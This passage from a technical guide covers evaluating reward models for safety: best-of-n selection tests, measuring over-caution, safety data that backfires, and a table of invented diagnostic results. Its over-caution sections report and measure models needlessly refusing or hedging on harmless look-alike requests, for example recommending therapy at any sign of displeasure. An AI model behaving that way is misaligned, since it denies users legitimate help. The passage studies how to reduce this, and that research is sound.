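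Wachi and colleagues also tried a selection rule that stays closer to a random choice among the responses that passed. It limited the increase with Beaver, but with Skywork it did worse than choosing the top-scoring response (8.7% against 6.8%).

A developer can run this test before training any policy. On held-out dangerous prompts, the system picks the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 responses, and experts judge the picks. The control is a random choice among the responses that pass the filter. If the share of dangerous picks rises with the number of candidates, the reward model favours dangerous responses. If it falls, the result is encouraging but doesn't show how a trained policy will behave, because training can make the policy often write responses that the original model almost never would.

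The policy test should compare a policy trained with the weighted reward model to one trained with an equally weighted reward model, using the same β and number of steps. Experts should read a random sample of responses to estimate the rate of harm. They should also read the highest-scoring responses, where the reward model's worst mistakes are likely to be.

### Measuring over-caution

In their 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that earlier policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They attributed this over-caution to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A flat refusal scored well on red-team prompts and is easier to learn than a good answer.

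The reward model's test set, like its training data, should include harmless cases that resemble the dangerous ones. For example, a question about killing a frozen computer process can accompany one about killing a person. For each harmless case, experts write or choose a good direct response and a cautious one that needlessly refuses or asks for confirmation. The reward model's over-caution is the share of these pairs in which the cautious response scores higher.

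For the policy, the developer counts refusals and needless hedging on two sets of harmless requests, one of requests that look dangerous and one drawn at random from ordinary use. The random set matters because a small rise in the refusal rate across ordinary use can add more refusals than a larger rise on requests that look dangerous. Suppose a service gets a million harmless requests a day, of which 2% look dangerous. A rise from 5% to 9% on those adds 800 refusals a day, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% on the rest adds 1,960. Testing each policy on 10,000 ordinary requests is usually enough to detect the smaller rise.

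The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests is not a measure of its safety. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts was practically unrelated to its vulnerability to attacks. The audit compared finished models from different developers. But within a single training recipe, the two often change together, so the developer should plot both for every weight.

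*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that safety training brought two models' success at resisting harmful prompts above 90%, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that only looked toxic. These refusals appeared early in training because the models represent toxic prompts and their look-alikes similarly, so learning to refuse one affects the other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to wording that harmful and harmless requests share, and reduces it by training on harmless requests that contain the same wording.

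The form of the refusal may also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on explanations of why a request was harmful refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements. This held with anywhere from 256 to 2,048 safety examples. For a reward model, this suggests using informative safe responses in the dangerous comparisons, so that the preferred response isn't always a stock apology.

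### When more safety data makes things worse

Adding safety data can lower a model's general ability more than it raises safety. Tan and colleagues mixed different amounts of safety data with about 260,000 general examples. Going from 20,000 safety examples to 60,000 raised the Llama model's safety on the difficult search requests from 70.9% to 77.6%, but lowered its average on a set of knowledge, reasoning and coding tests from 67.3% to 59.8%. With 14,000 examples in a chosen balance of types, and a training method that excludes parts of the data it classifies as uninformative, safety reached 90.2% and the average stayed at 67.9%. The tests measure ability, not refusals, so some of the lost helpfulness may be unrelated to caution.

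Adding safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on tasks such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety data, the Llama 3 model gave unsafe answers to 20.2% of harmful prompts, averaged over seven tasks. With random examples from the BeaverTails data set the figure rose to 59.2%, but with random examples from Aegis, another safety data set, it fell to 7.5%. They suspect that noisy examples in BeaverTails caused the rise. When they instead selected BeaverTails examples whose reference answer was much closer to a refusal than the model's own answer, the figure fell to 13.7%.

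These models learned to imitate the safety answers, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons. The numbers therefore don't apply to reward models, but unchecked safety data is a danger for them too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found that safety improvements usually came with more refusals on XSTest.

Safety can improve while over-refusal falls. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) describes a preference data set for models that read images and text, with pairs of safe and unsafe cases that share the same written question. As the training data grew from 1,000 examples to 20,000, the average safety score rose from 87.9 to 95.9 and over-refusal rose from 4.1 to 8.9. With the full data set, safety reached 96.9 and over-refusal fell to 6.3. The matched harmless cases may explain that drop, though the scaling results alone can't show that.

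### From symptoms to changes

The table shows invented results for a developer who raises the weight on each dangerous comparison from 1 to 50. The test figures come from held-out scenarios.

| Symptom | Example | Likely cause | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on dangerous comparisons stays the same | 70% before and after, in training and testing | The labels don't reflect safety, the input lacks context, or the software cancels the weight | Check that the weight reaches the gradients, then relabel for harm or add the context |
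| Training and test accuracy diverge | Training rises from 80% to 99%, testing falls from 78% to 77% | The network has memorised the 200 pairs | Lower the weight, repeat the pairs less often and collect new scenarios |
| Refusals rise | The refusal wins on 19% of harmless look-alikes, up from 6% | The model reacts to topic or wording | Add matching harmless pairs, then try a smaller weight |
| Ordinary accuracy falls | 75% to 71% | Too little capacity, or noisy updates from heavily weighted pairs | Use a larger model, spread dangerous pairs evenly over batches or train a separate cost model |
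| Results vary between seeds | 4, 11 and 17 errors in 200 | The effective sample size is too small | Lower the cap on weights and add comparisons |
| The reward model passes but selection does harm | Dangerous picks rise from 2% with one candidate to 9% with 256 | High-scoring errors that the test set lacks | Label the top-scoring responses, add them to the training data and repeat the test |

When accuracy doesn't change, the labels are the first thing to suspect. Elhassan and colleagues found that in 19.8% of the clinical votes they studied, the preferred answer was no better than the other on any of the safety criteria.

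If refusals rise and ordinary accuracy also falls, the developer can first add the matching harmless pairs at the same weight. If both problems persist, the developer can train a larger model on the same data to test whether capacity is the cause. Changing the weight, the data and the model all at once might fix the problems, but the developer would not know which change worked.
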